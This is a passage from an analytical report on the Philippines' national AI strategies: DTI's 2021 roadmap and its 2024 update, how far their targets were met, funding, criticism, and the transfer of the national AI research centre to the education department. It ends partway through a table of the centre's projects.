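# The Philippines' national AI strategies: the 2021 roadmap, its 2024 update and how far they were carried out

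## The 2021 roadmap and its targets

The Philippines has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since 5 May 2021, when the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched its National AI Strategy Roadmap. DTI released an updated version in July 2024. In both versions, it aimed to make the country a regional centre for AI, with a national research centre leading the work. Other departments have since taken over much of the agenda, with strategies and centres of their own.

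Four departments matter here. DTI looks after trade, investment and small firms, and it approached AI as industrial policy. The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) pays for research and for science scholarships. The Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), which dates from 2016, coordinates the government's computer systems and answers for internet connectivity. The Department of Education (DepEd) runs the public schools, and in 2025 it took over DTI's research centre. The main documents and centres are these:

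- May 2021: DTI launches the National AI Strategy Roadmap (the "2021 roadmap"), with a plan for a National Center for AI Research (N-CAIR).
- July 2024: DTI launches the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0) and opens a Center for AI Research (CAIR).
- May 2025: President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approves DOST's National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH), which runs to 2028.
- 2025: CAIR moves to DepEd and becomes the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR).
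- February 2026: DOST opens the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI).

Despite their similar names, NAISR 2.0 and NAIS-PH are separate strategies from different departments. NAISR 2.0 is DTI's revision of its own 2021 roadmap, and the OECD's policy database lists it with the same two pillars, four dimensions and seven imperatives.

### How DTI made the roadmap

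Work on the roadmap began in 2019. That July, Rafaelita Aldaba, the DTI undersecretary in charge of innovation, announced a task force of seven agencies: DTI, DOST, DICT, DepEd, the agriculture department, the Commission on Higher Education (CHED) and the economic planning agency, NEDA (Parrocha, *Gov't crafting AI road map to improve PH productivity*). Aldaba described an existing draft as "very broad" and the work of "a few people", and wanted the task force to refine it before the public saw it.

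DTI then hired two data scientists, Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara of the Asian Institute of Management, a graduate business school. Aldaba signed the agreement with them on 7 November, according to BusinessWorld's *DTI engages data scientists for AI industry road map*. BusinessMirror's *PHL artificial intelligence road map in the works, DTI chief Lopez says* (2019) describes their task as analysing how AI would affect the country's industries and workers and recommending policies such as training programmes and AI labs. Focus groups with more than 30 executives and company founders from the country's three main island groups supplied much of the list of research projects.

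Trade secretary Ramon Lopez presented the roadmap by livestream during the pandemic. More agencies were involved by then, and DTI (2021) credited nine others in its staff newsletter, including the finance and labour departments and the technical training authority, TESDA. Crismundo (2021), in *DTI eyes PH as AI powerhouse in region*, reported that the launch put the Philippines among the first 50 countries with a national AI policy. Lopez made a commercial case for the roadmap. The country already had a large business process outsourcing industry, made up of call centres and back offices that serve foreign companies, and in the launch announcement DTI (2021) quoted him describing data processing and AI services as the "next high-value service-winner" after outsourcing.

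### The economic case

The headline number came from an October 2020 report by the consultancy Kearney and the Singaporean investment company EDBI, which estimated that AI could raise Philippine GDP by 12%, or $92 billion, by 2030. The slides in Aldaba's *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines* give the 12% as a share of 2030 GDP. That implies an economy of roughly $770 billion, about twice the $370 billion that DTI used for the economy at the time. The same slides show the Philippines with the smallest dollar gain of six Southeast Asian countries, compared with $109 billion for Vietnam and $366 billion for Indonesia.

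Kearney's figure was an estimate of potential gains. In the roadmap, DTI attached the condition "provided that favorable actions are taken" and added that the gains would depend on whether business leaders were willing to reorganise entire processes and spend more on technology. Lopez repeated the figure without the condition in the launch speech that DTI published. The estimate also can't show how much a government plan would contribute, since companies may adopt AI without one.

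To describe the risks, DTI cited a 2017 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 48% of what Filipino employees do, "equivalent to 18.2 million jobs", could be automated. Agriculture accounted for 6 million of these, retail for 3.4 million and manufacturing for 2.4 million. The estimate adds up the activities that machines could technically perform and converts them into whole jobs. It is not a forecast of job losses, and DTI noted that a workplace needs mechanised equipment and sensors before AI can take over much of its work. The estimate also predates today's language models and falls most heavily on physical work in predictable settings, so it is a poor guide to the future of call centres, which Lopez was hopeful about.

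### Two pillars, 42 tasks

The framework has four levels. The top level has two pillars, taken from the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the British news company Tortoise Media. "Implementation" covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, and "innovation" covers research and development. DTI left out the index's third pillar, investment. It reasoned that writing a national strategy was already part of that pillar and that commercial investment was involved in both of the others. As a result, the plan covers funding only in a few tasks and a short closing chapter.

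Under its pillars, the roadmap sets out four dimensions, seven imperatives and 42 strategic tasks. Each task is a single action listed with one or more agencies.

| Dimension | Imperatives | Tasks | Agency named most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure | Build a connected environment; improve access to data and its use | 1–12 | DICT (9 of 12) |
| Research and development | Push the boundaries of AI; accelerate innovation with AI | 13–27 | DOST (14 of 15) |
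| Workforce development | Transform education; upskill and reskill workers | 28–39 | DOST (9 of 12) |
| Regulation | Build an AI ecosystem "conscience" | 40–42 | DTI, DOST and NEDA (3 of 3) |

DTI wrote the plan and is named on 26 tasks, while DOST is named on 33. Only four tasks have a single responsible agency (DICT for two and CHED for two). Most of the work therefore fell to departments that did not take orders from DTI. The task tables list the responsible agencies but give no deadlines or costs.

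Under task 6, for example, DTI wanted all public data to be open, free and downloadable in a form ready for analysis. The government had scored only 30% in the Global Open Data Index, which checks such things as whether a dataset is current, free and machine-readable. A 2016 executive order already let citizens request records from the executive branch, but DTI wanted agencies to publish good datasets before anyone asked. It looked to House Bill 7786, which Representative Pablo Garcia had filed in September 2020, to give this legal force, and reasoned that passing the bill would satisfy task 6. The outcome therefore depended largely on Congress, which is not among the responsible agencies.

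Tasks 7 and 8 build on that one. Task 7 is a national data centre, a "one-stop-shop" where agencies, universities and companies could store and exchange datasets, including some private ones. Task 8 is a national research cloud, which would rent cheap computing power to researchers and small firms that could not afford their own machines. The idea came from a Stanford University proposal to the US government. DTI gave both tasks to DOST and DICT, and both facilities were to end up inside N-CAIR. This is sensible enough, since AI research needs data and computing power and few Philippine universities could buy either on their own. But the data centre would have little to hold without open data, and neither facility would have its intended home without N-CAIR.

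The research tasks draw on existing programmes. Task 16 would expand a DOST scheme called CRADLE, which requires universities and research institutes to solve a problem for a local company, and DTI wanted the company to then use the resulting tool. Task 19 calls for an office to sell research results, modelled on the commercial arm of Singapore's state research agency. Under task 24, the government might invest in venture capital funds on condition that they invested more in the Philippines. Task 17 covers student research placements in companies. DTI's example was the master's programme in data science at the Asian Institute of Management, whose students had handled 25 company projects in two years. The companies and other stakeholders valued the potential benefit at $10 million for 2019 and $40 million for 2020. The institute also employed the roadmap's two consultants.

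DTI wanted data science taught throughout the secondary curriculum (task 28) and in general education at university (task 33), but the bottleneck was teachers, as it counted "less than a handful" of institutions that trained them in the subject. It proposed a government-funded course in which teachers would study online and then meet, in person or by video, to work out how the material applied to their own classes. For people already in work, DTI, TESDA and NEDA were to identify the jobs most vulnerable to automation and map the skills that need replacing (task 39).

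Three of the roadmap's 42 tasks concern regulation. Two cover fair competition for small firms and easier business rules. The third, task 42, is to set up a committee of academics, human rights lawyers, ethicists and industry experts to guard against misuse of data and algorithms. DTI suggested that such a committee look to the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and transparency. It did not propose an AI law or give the committee enforcement powers.

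### A council and a sum of money

DTI proposed an AI Council to "steer and oversee" the work, with members from DTI, DOST, NEDA, DICT, CHED, TESDA, industry and universities. Academic members needed both a publication record and finished projects with companies, and a footnote "highly recommended" that government members hold doctorates. DTI was vague about the council's authority, and the passage gives no chair, legal basis or date. The National AI Council of 2026 belongs to a later round of policy.

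The funding chapter is just as brief. DTI put the country's research and development spending at less than 0.2% of GDP, about $0.8 billion a year, and proposed doubling it by adding about 38.5 billion pesos. This would bring the total to about 0.4% of GDP, well short of the 1% that DTI took as its benchmark. DTI did not divide the extra money among the 42 tasks or the agencies. In support of the increase, it cited returns of 20–40% on AI investment in other countries and Kearney's table of successful business uses, such as predicting machine failures, which cut maintenance costs by more than 30%. These results come from well-chosen corporate projects and are little evidence of what a public research budget would earn. The chapter offers no other support for the claim that the spending would "immediately bear fruit".

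### What became of the targets

DTI listed seven ways to track progress, but most of them cannot show whether the roadmap succeeded. For instance, it planned to track the country's school and university rankings and its labour market efficiency, but set no target level for either. Another measure, an index of AI's return on investment and fairness, did not yet exist. DTI gave numbers only for the Global Innovation Index, the arrival of big companies, and internet speed.

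The innovation target is the easiest to check because the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes the index each year. In 2020 the Philippines ranked 50th of 131 economies. DTI expected that successful use of AI in companies and government services would lift the country into the top 30 worldwide within five years, and into the top three in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The Philippine Star's editorial *Slipping innovation* (2026) gives the later ranks as 59th in 2022, 56th in 2023, 53rd in 2024, 50th in 2025 and 52nd of 139 in 2026. The country's rank was about the same at the end of the five years as at the start, whether they are counted from the 2020 ranking or from the roadmap's launch.

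The Philippines missed the regional goal as well. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines breaks into top 50 of Global Innovation Index* (2025) put the country fifth in ASEAN in 2025. In 2026 it ranked no higher than fourth, since Singapore was 5th in the world, according to Xinhua's *Singapore ranks 5th in Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026), and Vietnam and Thailand were 43rd and 44th, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). By then the government had lowered its targets. Its national development plan for 2023 to 2028 aimed for 49th place worldwide in 2026 and only 43rd by 2028, as Manila Bulletin noted.

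The detail behind the rank is more useful than the rank itself, which also depends on how many economies take part and how they perform. In 2021 DTI named human capital and research, infrastructure, institutions and market sophistication as the areas with the most room to improve. On WIPO's 2025 country page, human capital and research is still the weakest area, at 90th, while knowledge and technology outputs rank 38th. The gap between outputs and inputs widened in 2026, when the country ranked 49th for outputs and 69th for inputs, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH ranks 52nd in 2026 Global Innovation Index as innovation inputs slip* (2026). The Philippines produces a good deal from limited inputs, and the roadmap was meant to change those inputs. For example, tasks 23 and 24 included tax breaks and incentives for investors, which were supposed to help startups raise money. But after the 2026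 results, Rosemarie Edillon, an undersecretary in the planning department, said that growing startups still register overseas to do so, particularly in Singapore. Even a top-30 finish would have been weak evidence for the roadmap, though, because the index combines 79 indicators of innovation in general.

DTI's second target was to attract at least five "recognized brands/companies" by 2023 "as a result of the Roadmap". A technology company would count if it was among the world's 100 largest by market value. Manufacturers had to be top-tier suppliers, and for agriculture DTI pointed to a market research firm's list of leading companies. DTI set no baseline, so it is unclear whether a firm already in the country could count by expanding. It also gave no method for deciding whether a company had come because of the roadmap or for another reason, such as the new corporate tax incentives that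 DTI mentions in the same paragraph. At the launch, Aldaba called N-CAIR important for drawing the AI research of Google, Facebook and Amazon to the Philippines. But DTI did not open its research centre until July 2024, so no company that arrived by 2023 can have come to work with a functioning centre.

The figures for internet speed have improved most. In October 2020 the testing company Ookla measured average downloads of 17.83 megabits per second (Mbps) on Philippine mobile networks and 27.07 on fixed lines, less than half the global averages of about 40 and 90. DTI wanted economic zones, government offices, universities and research institutes to reach at least those global averages. Newsbytes.PH's *Converge tops SpeedGeo PH broadband speed ranking for Oct.-Sept* (2026) gives an average of 108.3 Mbps for the whole fixed market in the year to September 2026. Lamiel's *Metro Manila, Cebu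 Lag Behind ASEAN Nomad Hubs* (2026) reports an Ookla median of 75.57 Mbps for mobile in Metro Manila in the second quarter of 2026.

Both figures exceed the numbers set in 2021, but the comparison is imperfect. The fixed-line average comes from a different measuring firm than the 2020 baseline, and the mobile figure covers only the capital region, which is probably better served than most of the country. DTI also tied its target to the global average, which changes over time, so the target may no longer be 90 Mbps. An average over all customers also doesn't show what speeds an economic zone in Mindanao or a state university gets. DICT now publishes a quarterly report on connection quality, which is the source of the provider ranking in Newsbytes.PH's *Converge tops DICT broadband speed, latency rankings* (2026). Checking the 2021 target would require the same measurements broken down by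 location.

Internet speeds could well have risen as much without tasks 1 to 5 of the roadmap. The networks in these rankings belong to private companies such as Converge, PLDT and Globe, which were competing for customers. The two government programmes that DTI cited in support of its goal, DICT's National Broadband Plan and its free public Wi-Fi scheme, had begun before 2021.

DTI's target for households was much lower, at least 1 Mbps in each direction for every home. Average speeds were already far above that in 2020, so the target was about coverage, which speed tests do not measure because they leave out homes with no connection. Fibre figures do not measure it either, because a phone signal can easily deliver 1 Mbps. Rosales (2026), in *Philippines fiber linkage among lowest in Asia-Pacific*, attributes the low take-up of home fibre to a preference for mobile data, which is cheaper.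 Checking whether the target was met would require a count of the homes with neither fibre nor a phone signal.

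## The 2024 update, NAISR 2.0

DTI launched the second version of its roadmap and its research centre, CAIR, on 3 July 2024. Alfredo Pascual was trade secretary by then, and Aldaba was still the undersecretary in charge of innovation. In its announcement the day before, DTI (2024) gave two reasons for the revision. The first was technical progress, above all in generative AI (ChatGPT came out 18 months after the 2021 roadmap). The second was ethics and governance, which the 2021 roadmap had covered mainly in one of its 42 tasks. The Asian Development Bank supported the work, though DTI did not say how much the bank contributed or in what form.

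DTI also wanted to deal with practical obstacles, which it listed in a release after the launch (DTI, 2024): the small number of uses found for AI so far, a shortage of people and equipment in industry, firms' difficulty in drawing up data strategies, and uncertainty about the law. The economic case had changed little. At the launch, Balisacan (2024), head of the planning agency NEDA, put the potential gain at 2.6 trillion pesos a year if businesses adopted AI, in *Message of Support*. That is about 11% of GDP in 2023, close to Kearney's 12%, which depended on much the same condition.

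DTI seems to have launched a draft. Two Manila lawyers, Tupaz and Escobiñas (2024), reported in *Philippines* that DTI aimed to finalise it by the end of 2024, and they based their comparison of the two versions on DTI's talks and slides. In February 2025 a NEDA team still cited it as a draft in *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (Uy, Libre and colleagues, 2025). Most public information about its contents comes from DTI's releases, a slide by CAIR's deputy head, and an entry in the OECD's policy database, *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026). The Philippine government's contact point submitted that entry in April 2026 and an OECD analyst edited it, so it is closer to an official summary than to an outside assessment.

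### The Tatak Pinoy Act

DTI described the roadmap's legal basis in two ways within a week. On 2 July it called the roadmap and CAIR "in line with" its work on Republic Act 11981, the Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act, which President Marcos had signed that February. On 5 July it placed them "under the mandate" of the Act. Tupaz and Escobiñas repeated the stronger version, writing of a "legislation mandate".

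The Congress of the Philippines' *Tatak Pinoy (Proudly Filipino) Act* (2024) does not mention AI. It requires a Tatak Pinoy Strategy, a multi-year plan to help domestic companies make more varied and more sophisticated products. The strategy has five pillars: human resources, infrastructure, technology and innovation, investments, and sound financial management. A council chaired by the trade secretary writes it, and the president approves it. The only roadmap the Act calls for is under the human resources pillar and covers the supply of skilled workers to industries that the council selects.

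The dates also suggest that the Act did not mandate NAISR 2.0. The Act took effect in mid-March 2024 and gave the council eight months to submit its strategy to the president. DTI launched NAISR 2.0 less than four months into that period, after consultations that had begun in 2019, according to the OECD entry.

The council's link to NAISR 2.0 is administrative. Congress made DTI's Competitiveness and Innovation Group, which Aldaba headed, the council's interim secretariat, and the same group was responsible for NAISR 2.0. The Act also directs the council to work with DOST on research that industry can use, which could easily include AI.

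DTI would have gained a reporting requirement for its AI tasks by getting them into the Tatak Pinoy Strategy. Agencies must report periodically to the council on their part in that strategy, and the council must publish an annual account of the results. Neither DTI roadmap is known to have had such a requirement. The Act would have brought little new money at first, because Congress charged the initial costs to the agencies' existing budgets.

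### From 42 tasks to 30

DTI kept the structure of 2021 and changed some of what was in it.

| | 2021 roadmap | NAISR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic tasks | 42 | 30 |
| Objectives | 5 | 6 |
| Imperatives | 7 | 7 |
| Fourth dimension | Regulation | AI Governance and Ethics |
| R&D spending as a share of GDP | From under 0.2% to about 0.4% | From 0.30% to 1% |

Five of the six objectives come from the first roadmap. They concern competitive industries, research priorities, a workforce ready for new jobs, attracting large companies, and cooperation between government, companies and universities. In an early presentation of the first roadmap, Aldaba spoke of *maintaining* the competitiveness of local industry, and by 2024 the aim was to increase it. The sixth objective, responsible AI governance, is new.

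The cut from 42 tasks to 30 should make the list easier to manage. Neither DTI's releases nor the OECD entry lists the 30 tasks, so it is unclear which of the original 42 DTI had finished, merged or dropped. The revision, three years after the first version, would have been a good time to report on this.

The seven imperatives are almost the same as before. CAIR's deputy head, Ibañez (2025), in *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science*, listed them with the agencies assigned to each:

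| Imperative | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Build a robust connected and networked environment | DICT |
| Improve data access and value extraction | DICT, the statistics authority, DOST, CHED, DTI |
| Transform education and nurture future AI talents | DepEd, CHED, TESDA |
| Upskill and reskill the workforce | CHED, TESDA, DOST, the labour department, DTI, DICT |
| Build an AI ecosystem "conscience" | DTI, the competition commission, the intellectual property office, DICT, the Anti-Red Tape Authority, DOST |
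| Master and push the boundaries of AI; accelerate innovation through AI R&D | DTI, DOST, DICT and CHED for both; NEDA and the labour, finance and budget departments for one of the two |

The clearest improvement is in the first row, on connectivity. Aldaba's early presentation named five agencies for it, including DTI and the interior department. Ibañez names only DICT, the department able to act on it. The three education agencies, DepEd, CHED and TESDA, are now responsible for the education imperative, for which Aldaba had listed DTI and DOST.

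Elsewhere, agencies still share much of the work. DICT appears under six of the seven imperatives, and DTI, DOST and CHED under five each. According to the OECD entry, NAISR 2.0 assigns "lead responsibilities" for its tasks. If so, it improves on the 2021 roadmap, which listed several agencies beside most tasks without naming a lead. But a lead agency would have had no authority over the others, because NAISR 2.0 was a DTI document with no law or executive order behind it.

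### The ethics committee

The change from "Regulation" to "AI Governance and Ethics" was a change of subject as well as name, since most of the 2021 regulatory tasks had been about business conditions. In NAISR 2.0, DTI called for a governance framework that could adapt as the technology changed, to be written with the privacy and competition regulators and the intellectual property office.

NAISR 2.0 also proposed a committee of experts in AI and data ethics to oversee the use of AI, ensure compliance and advise on regulation. The proposal broadens the committee in task 42 of the first roadmap, which suggests that DTI had not set that one up. The new committee does not seem to have been formed either. Uy and colleagues left it out of their early-2025 list of government AI initiatives and recommended creating an oversight body. In April 2026 the OECD entry still described the committee as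 a proposal, without members or a starting date.

It is also unclear which rules the committee would have enforced. Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance*, a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, lists at least six AI bills in the House of Representatives, all stalled at the committee stage.

Agencies with their own legal powers made more progress, and they did not need DTI's roadmap to do so. In December 2024 the National Privacy Commission issued guidelines on how the existing Data Privacy Act applies to AI systems that process personal data. The same year, DICT and the Civil Service Commission drafted principles for government use of AI.

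### One per cent of GDP

The most ambitious numerical target in NAISR 2.0 is for research and development spending. DTI wanted to raise this spending from 0.30% of GDP, by its own figure, to 1%, the level UNESCO recommends. In 2021, DTI had asked only for enough to reach about 0.4%.

The Manila Times (2025) gives the country's GDP as $437 billion, or about 24.3 trillion pesos at the average exchange rate for 2023. At 0.30% of GDP, spending on research and development of every kind was roughly 73 billion pesos a year. Raising it to 1% would bring it to 243 billion, an increase of 170 billion pesos a year, only part of which would have gone to AI. That increase is more than four times the 38.5 billion pesos that DTI had asked for in 2021.

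DTI called this a national R&D "budget", which makes it sound like government money. But the ratio also counts what companies spend, and in the Philippines they spend more than the state does. In the national development plan, the planning agency, DEPDev (2023), as NEDA is now called, put the government's share at 39% and the private sector's at 61%. If those shares held, the bill would look like this:

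| | At 0.30% of GDP | At 1% of GDP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 28 billion pesos | 95 billion | 66 billion |
| Private sector | 44 billion pesos | 148 billion | 104 billion |
| Total | 73 billion pesos | 243 billion | 170 billion |

(The figures are rounded.) Companies would have had to provide the larger share. The government can use tax breaks or grants to encourage them to do research, but it can't order them to.

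The government's own R&D budget was falling. GMA News reports figures from Agham, a scientists' advocacy group, that put it at 20.3 billion pesos in 2022, 19 billion in 2023 and 18.2 billion in 2024. These figures probably cover less than the government share in the table, which is 28 billion. Even so, a budget that had shrunk by a tenth in two years was a poor starting point for an increase of 66 billion.

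The available figures don't show whether the ratio rose after the launch. The latest public ratio in the GMA News report is 0.32%, for 2018. DTI's 0.30% was probably much the same measurement, rounded down. If so, the baseline was about six years old when DTI announced the target, and it predated the first roadmap. The apparent rise from "less than 0.2%" in the 2021 document to 0.30% in 2024 would then reflect newer data and would not be evidence of what the roadmap achieved.

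Explained PH's *Hidden Numbers* has the same problem. It counts 0.32% as a failure to reach the development plan's 2024 target of 0.40%. The country may well have missed that target, but the 0.32% figure dates from 2018 and can't show it. The 0.40% target is more useful as a comparison with DTI's goal. The government's main economic plan set a target only slightly higher, with a fixed date, while DTI called for more than three times the current ratio and gave no date in its launch release.

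### Criticism of the roadmap

The most thorough published critique is *AI and Philippines' economic strategic directions*, a two-part BusinessWorld article from December 2025 by Cesar Polvorosa, an economist at a Canadian university. In the first part, Polvorosa calls the roadmap "strong in vision but short in operational detail". For instance, it includes the need for talent but does not specify how much the country should invest in it. Polvorosa also mentions plans for a national high-performance computing system and points out that electricity in the Philippines is among the most expensive in Asia. Such a system would use a great deal of power, so it is a serious omission if DTI did not budget for the electricity.

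Polvorosa also argues that DTI treated AI mainly as a technology and did not connect it properly with industrial policy, exports or farming. This criticism seems less fair, because the first objective of NAISR 2.0 is about the competitiveness of local industries, and DTI presented the whole document as part of its industrial strategy. But the industrial strategy required by the Tatak Pinoy Act did not yet exist when DTI launched the roadmap.

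Polvorosa (2025) cites better evidence on adoption, a 2025 survey by the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a government think tank. It found that only 14.9% of firms used any form of AI, although more than 90% had computers and nearly 80% had an internet connection. Faster internet alone is therefore unlikely to get the rest to adopt AI. DTI had named some of the other obstacles, such as weak data strategies and a lack of trained people. Polvorosa proposes grants, shared professional services and easier access to cloud tools for small firms, which make up nearly all Philippine businesses.

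Polvorosa and the NEDA team agree that no agency is clearly in charge of AI. Polvorosa counts at least five departments and commissions with AI duties and finds no central authority able to coordinate their budgets and standards. Uy and colleagues at NEDA, whose note says its views are not necessarily the agency's, warned that the overlapping mandates of DICT, DOST and DTI "cause confusion and inefficiencies". They wanted a single national AI strategy, issued by executive order, with a lead agency and defined roles for the others. Their note also describes NAISR 2.0, so they evidently did not think it met this need.

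DTI was aware of the problem. At the launch, Pascual said that success depended on a "whole-of-nation approach" and on removing barriers between government, industry, universities and civil society. Balisacan offered NEDA's help but warned that public institutions' limited capacity was holding back AI oversight. These remarks came before the critiques and left unclear which department could overrule another.

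The critics disagree about regulation. Polvorosa wants enforceable standards instead of voluntary principles, and a national AI authority to harmonise them. Uy and colleagues also want an oversight body, but they would let each sector write its own rules according to risk, because uniform rules could stifle a technology that Philippine companies have barely begun to use. The low adoption figure gives their caution some support. But sector rules would still need regulators with the staff to write and enforce them, and Balisacan had said that this capacity was lacking.

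## The national AI research centre

DTI proposed its research centre mainly to help companies use AI. Today, under DepEd, the centre builds software for running public schools.

### N-CAIR as designed

Task 27 of the 2021 roadmap was to build N-CAIR. DTI's *National AI Strategy*, the roadmap document, gives the centre a wide range of duties. Its full-time scientists and engineers would do basic research on algorithms as well as projects for government and industry. They would also help small firms build tools from the firms' own data. Universities and startups would use the centre as an incubator, and multinational companies would do research there with Filipino scientists. N-CAIR would also run the national data centre and research cloud, and have its own supercomputers. DTI also suggested a "regulatory sandbox" at the centre, where companies could test new business models while the government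 worked out how to regulate them.

DTI proposed to build up to this gradually. The government would first pay for hackathons, focus groups and short research projects, with foreign referees helping to choose what to fund. Universities would supply some of the first researchers. DTI's examples of national centres included Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, and the Fraunhofer Big Data Alliance in Germany. But DTI gave no budget or staff numbers for N-CAIR, so the centre's intended size is unclear.

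The idea of private leadership came from the launch, where Lopez announced a "private sector-led" centre, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH to establish AI research center* (2021). He wanted companies to share its equipment instead of each buying their own. Monterola, one of the roadmap's two consultants, said private companies would run it. Jenina Ibañez (2021), in *Philippines plans to establish artificial intelligence research center*, also reported its priorities for the first three to five years: farming and aquaculture, transport and cities, manufacturing, healthcare, and disaster management. In the roadmap, however, DTI gave the task to five government agencies (DTI, DOST, NEDA, DICT and CHED) and did not explain how private management would work. Neither news report names a company that had agreed to run the centre or pay for it.

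### Two refused budgets

The centre did not open for another three years, mostly for lack of money. At a Senate hearing on 3 October 2023, Aldaba said that DTI had spent two years asking for 200 million pesos without success, according to GMA News' *PH as AI 'center of excellence' among DTI's goals*. Aldaba wanted the money for a building, salaries and supercomputers, as Malaya's *DTI seeks add'l budget for AI center* reported. The request was small, at about 2.5% of the 7.91 billion pesos in DTI's proposed budget for 2024. The government left the centre out of the spending plans it sent to Congress for 2023 and 2024. Aldaba did not explain why the budget department had turned down the request.

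Partner firms had by then provided a building in San Pedro, south of Manila, according to Inquirer's *DTI's AI research hub still unfunded in 2024 nat'l budget, says exec* (2023), but DTI could not make full use of it because it had no money for staff or computers. GMA News named the Aboitiz group and UnionBank as businesses that had offered space. The centre was still far from privately led, since DTI expected the government to pay for the staff and computers.

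Pascual also told the senators that the Asian Development Bank had offered a loan of $300 million to $400 million, and that DTI was therefore considering putting the centre inside a larger "innovation hub". The loan would have been roughly a hundred times the sum that DTI had failed to get from the budget department.

Senator Loren Legarda objected to waiting at least two years for a new building, fearing that the rest of ASEAN would have moved ahead by then. Aldaba replied that DTI was already holding workshops and seminars but needed money to hire researchers. DTI did need some money, but the centre opened nine months later with six named staff in an office, without a new building.

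Pascual told the hearing that the centre "supports industry, not academic research". He said its main users would be small firms, because large companies "can take care of themselves" by hiring consultants.

### CAIR at the trade department

DTI eventually funded CAIR from its money for the Tatak Pinoy Act. ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research* reported that DTI had received an extra 350.5 million pesos in its 2024 budget to fund CAIR. That was probably the budget for the whole Act, because in May 2024 Pascual had described "around P350 million" as DTI's money for implementing it (Tabile, BusinessWorld). That same month, Aldaba put CAIR's share at about 75 million pesos, according to Manila Bulletin's *Tatak Pinoy AI center to open in June*. At the launch, Pascual gave a figure of 70 million pesos for two years (Philippine News Agency, 2024).

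These last two figures are close but may cover different periods, because Aldaba seemed to be talking about 2024 alone. If Pascual was right, the centre had 35 million pesos a year. Either way, it had much less than the 200 million DTI had asked for.

It is unclear how much of this money the centre received or spent. The 2024 budget law, published by the budget department (DBM), lists eight locally funded projects for DTI, and neither CAIR nor Tatak Pinoy is among them. The money may have come from DTI's regular industry development programme, which had 839.8 million pesos. DTI as a whole used 86% of the cash available to it in 2024 and left 1.3 billion pesos unspent, according to Manila Bulletin's *Marcos admin spends 99% of 2024 cash allocation* (2025). Those figures don't show whether CAIR was short of cash, and there is no known public audit of the centre.

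In May, Aldaba had said CAIR would occupy a rented 1,000-square-metre floor in Makati, Manila's business district. It would share the floor with DTI offices, a demonstration factory for smart manufacturing and desks for startups. Pascual expected the centre to move later to a proposed innovation hub at the University of the Philippines.

Erika Legara, the roadmap's other consultant, led the team as chief AI and data officer, with Sebastian Ibañez as deputy. In its launch release, DTI (2024) also named four data scientists: Jose Marie Antonio Minoza, Alvin Alon, Sebastian Felipe Bundoc and Christian Villarin. These six people matched Aldaba's plan for six or seven data scientists, but they were a very small team for a centre meant to serve businesses of every size and train workers.

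DTI named two partners, and work with both was at an early stage. CAIR was exploring AI tools from the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services for government services, and planned to start with healthcare and move on to agriculture within the year. DTI was also talking to AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, about research on problems that Southeast Asian industries share. In May, Aldaba had said that DTI also hoped to attract other companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Siemens, but DTI was still writing the rules for choosing partners.

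Pascual wanted the centre to fund itself eventually by signing research contracts with companies, which would reduce its need for government money. Its target for the rest of 2024 was two projects for government and two for industry. CAIR had some contact with companies. *PH Consul General in San Francisco Engages Stakeholders in the Philippines*, from the Philippine Consulate General in San Francisco, shows CAIR staff at an AI workshop with the head of the electronics industry association. But there is no public sign that CAIR completed either industry project or earned any revenue.

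CAIR was therefore a government unit, although companies were supposed to lead the centre that Lopez announced in 2021. DTI hired the staff, rented the office and set the agenda, and companies were possible customers. This arrangement allowed the centre to open, since no company seems to have volunteered to pay for one, but it left CAIR dependent on the trade secretary's support.

### The move to the education department

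Pascual resigned within a month of the launch. The presidential palace announced his resignation on 31 July 2024 (Philstar.com, *Marcos appoints Cristina Aldeguer-Roque as acting DTI chief*, 2024). On 2 August, Marcos swore in Cristina Aldeguer-Roque, until then a DTI undersecretary, as acting secretary (Gita-Carlos, *PBBM names new acting DTI chief*, 2024).

DepEd launched the centre under its new name, E-CAIR, on 20 February 2025. As a senator, education secretary Sonny Angara had co-authored the Tatak Pinoy bill, which became the law behind the centre's funding. He told reporters that the centre had been under DTI, "but it seems like it's no longer a priority under the current administration", and that DepEd could use it for education (translated from Filipino by Chi in *'This is the future'*). He presumably meant DTI's new leadership, since he and Roque served the same president. Legara,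 who stayed on to run the centre, thanked Angara for "adopting" it. In its launch statement, DepEd (2025) credited CAIR's earlier work but did not mention DTI. It also announced a partnership with an organisation of Southeast Asian education ministries, through which it hoped to make the Philippines the region's hub for AI in education.

The two departments gave a friendlier account that April. On the 15th, Roque handed Angara ten high-powered computers, which DTI had bought with Tatak Pinoy money. Roque described the gift as "sharing the government's limited resources for optimum use", according to the Daily Guardian's *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education*. The departments planned to complete the transfer by June.

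Both accounts can be true, but Angara's explains more. A shortage of resources is a reason to share a centre, but DTI gave this one up, even though it was meant to serve companies. Roque came close to confirming Angara's account at the handover, saying that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research*. Eighteen months earlier, Pascual had told the Senate that the centre's purpose was to help small firms adopt AI. If DTI had only wanted to stop doing research, DOST would have been the more obvious place for industrial projects.

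According to Chi, the centre's staff were already designing tools for student well-being under DTI, before the move to DepEd. This made the move less surprising, and it suggests that CAIR spent some of its short time at DTI working for a client outside industry.

### What E-CAIR has built

By June 2025 E-CAIR had seven projects, all for DepEd. The descriptions of their purposes in the table come from Ibañez, and the midyear results come from Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025).

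| Project | Purpose | Stage in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DUNONG | Analyse results of the exam for aspiring school principals | Automated exam system and dashboards |
| TALINO | Match schools' needs with private donors | First phase with the donor programme's secretariat |
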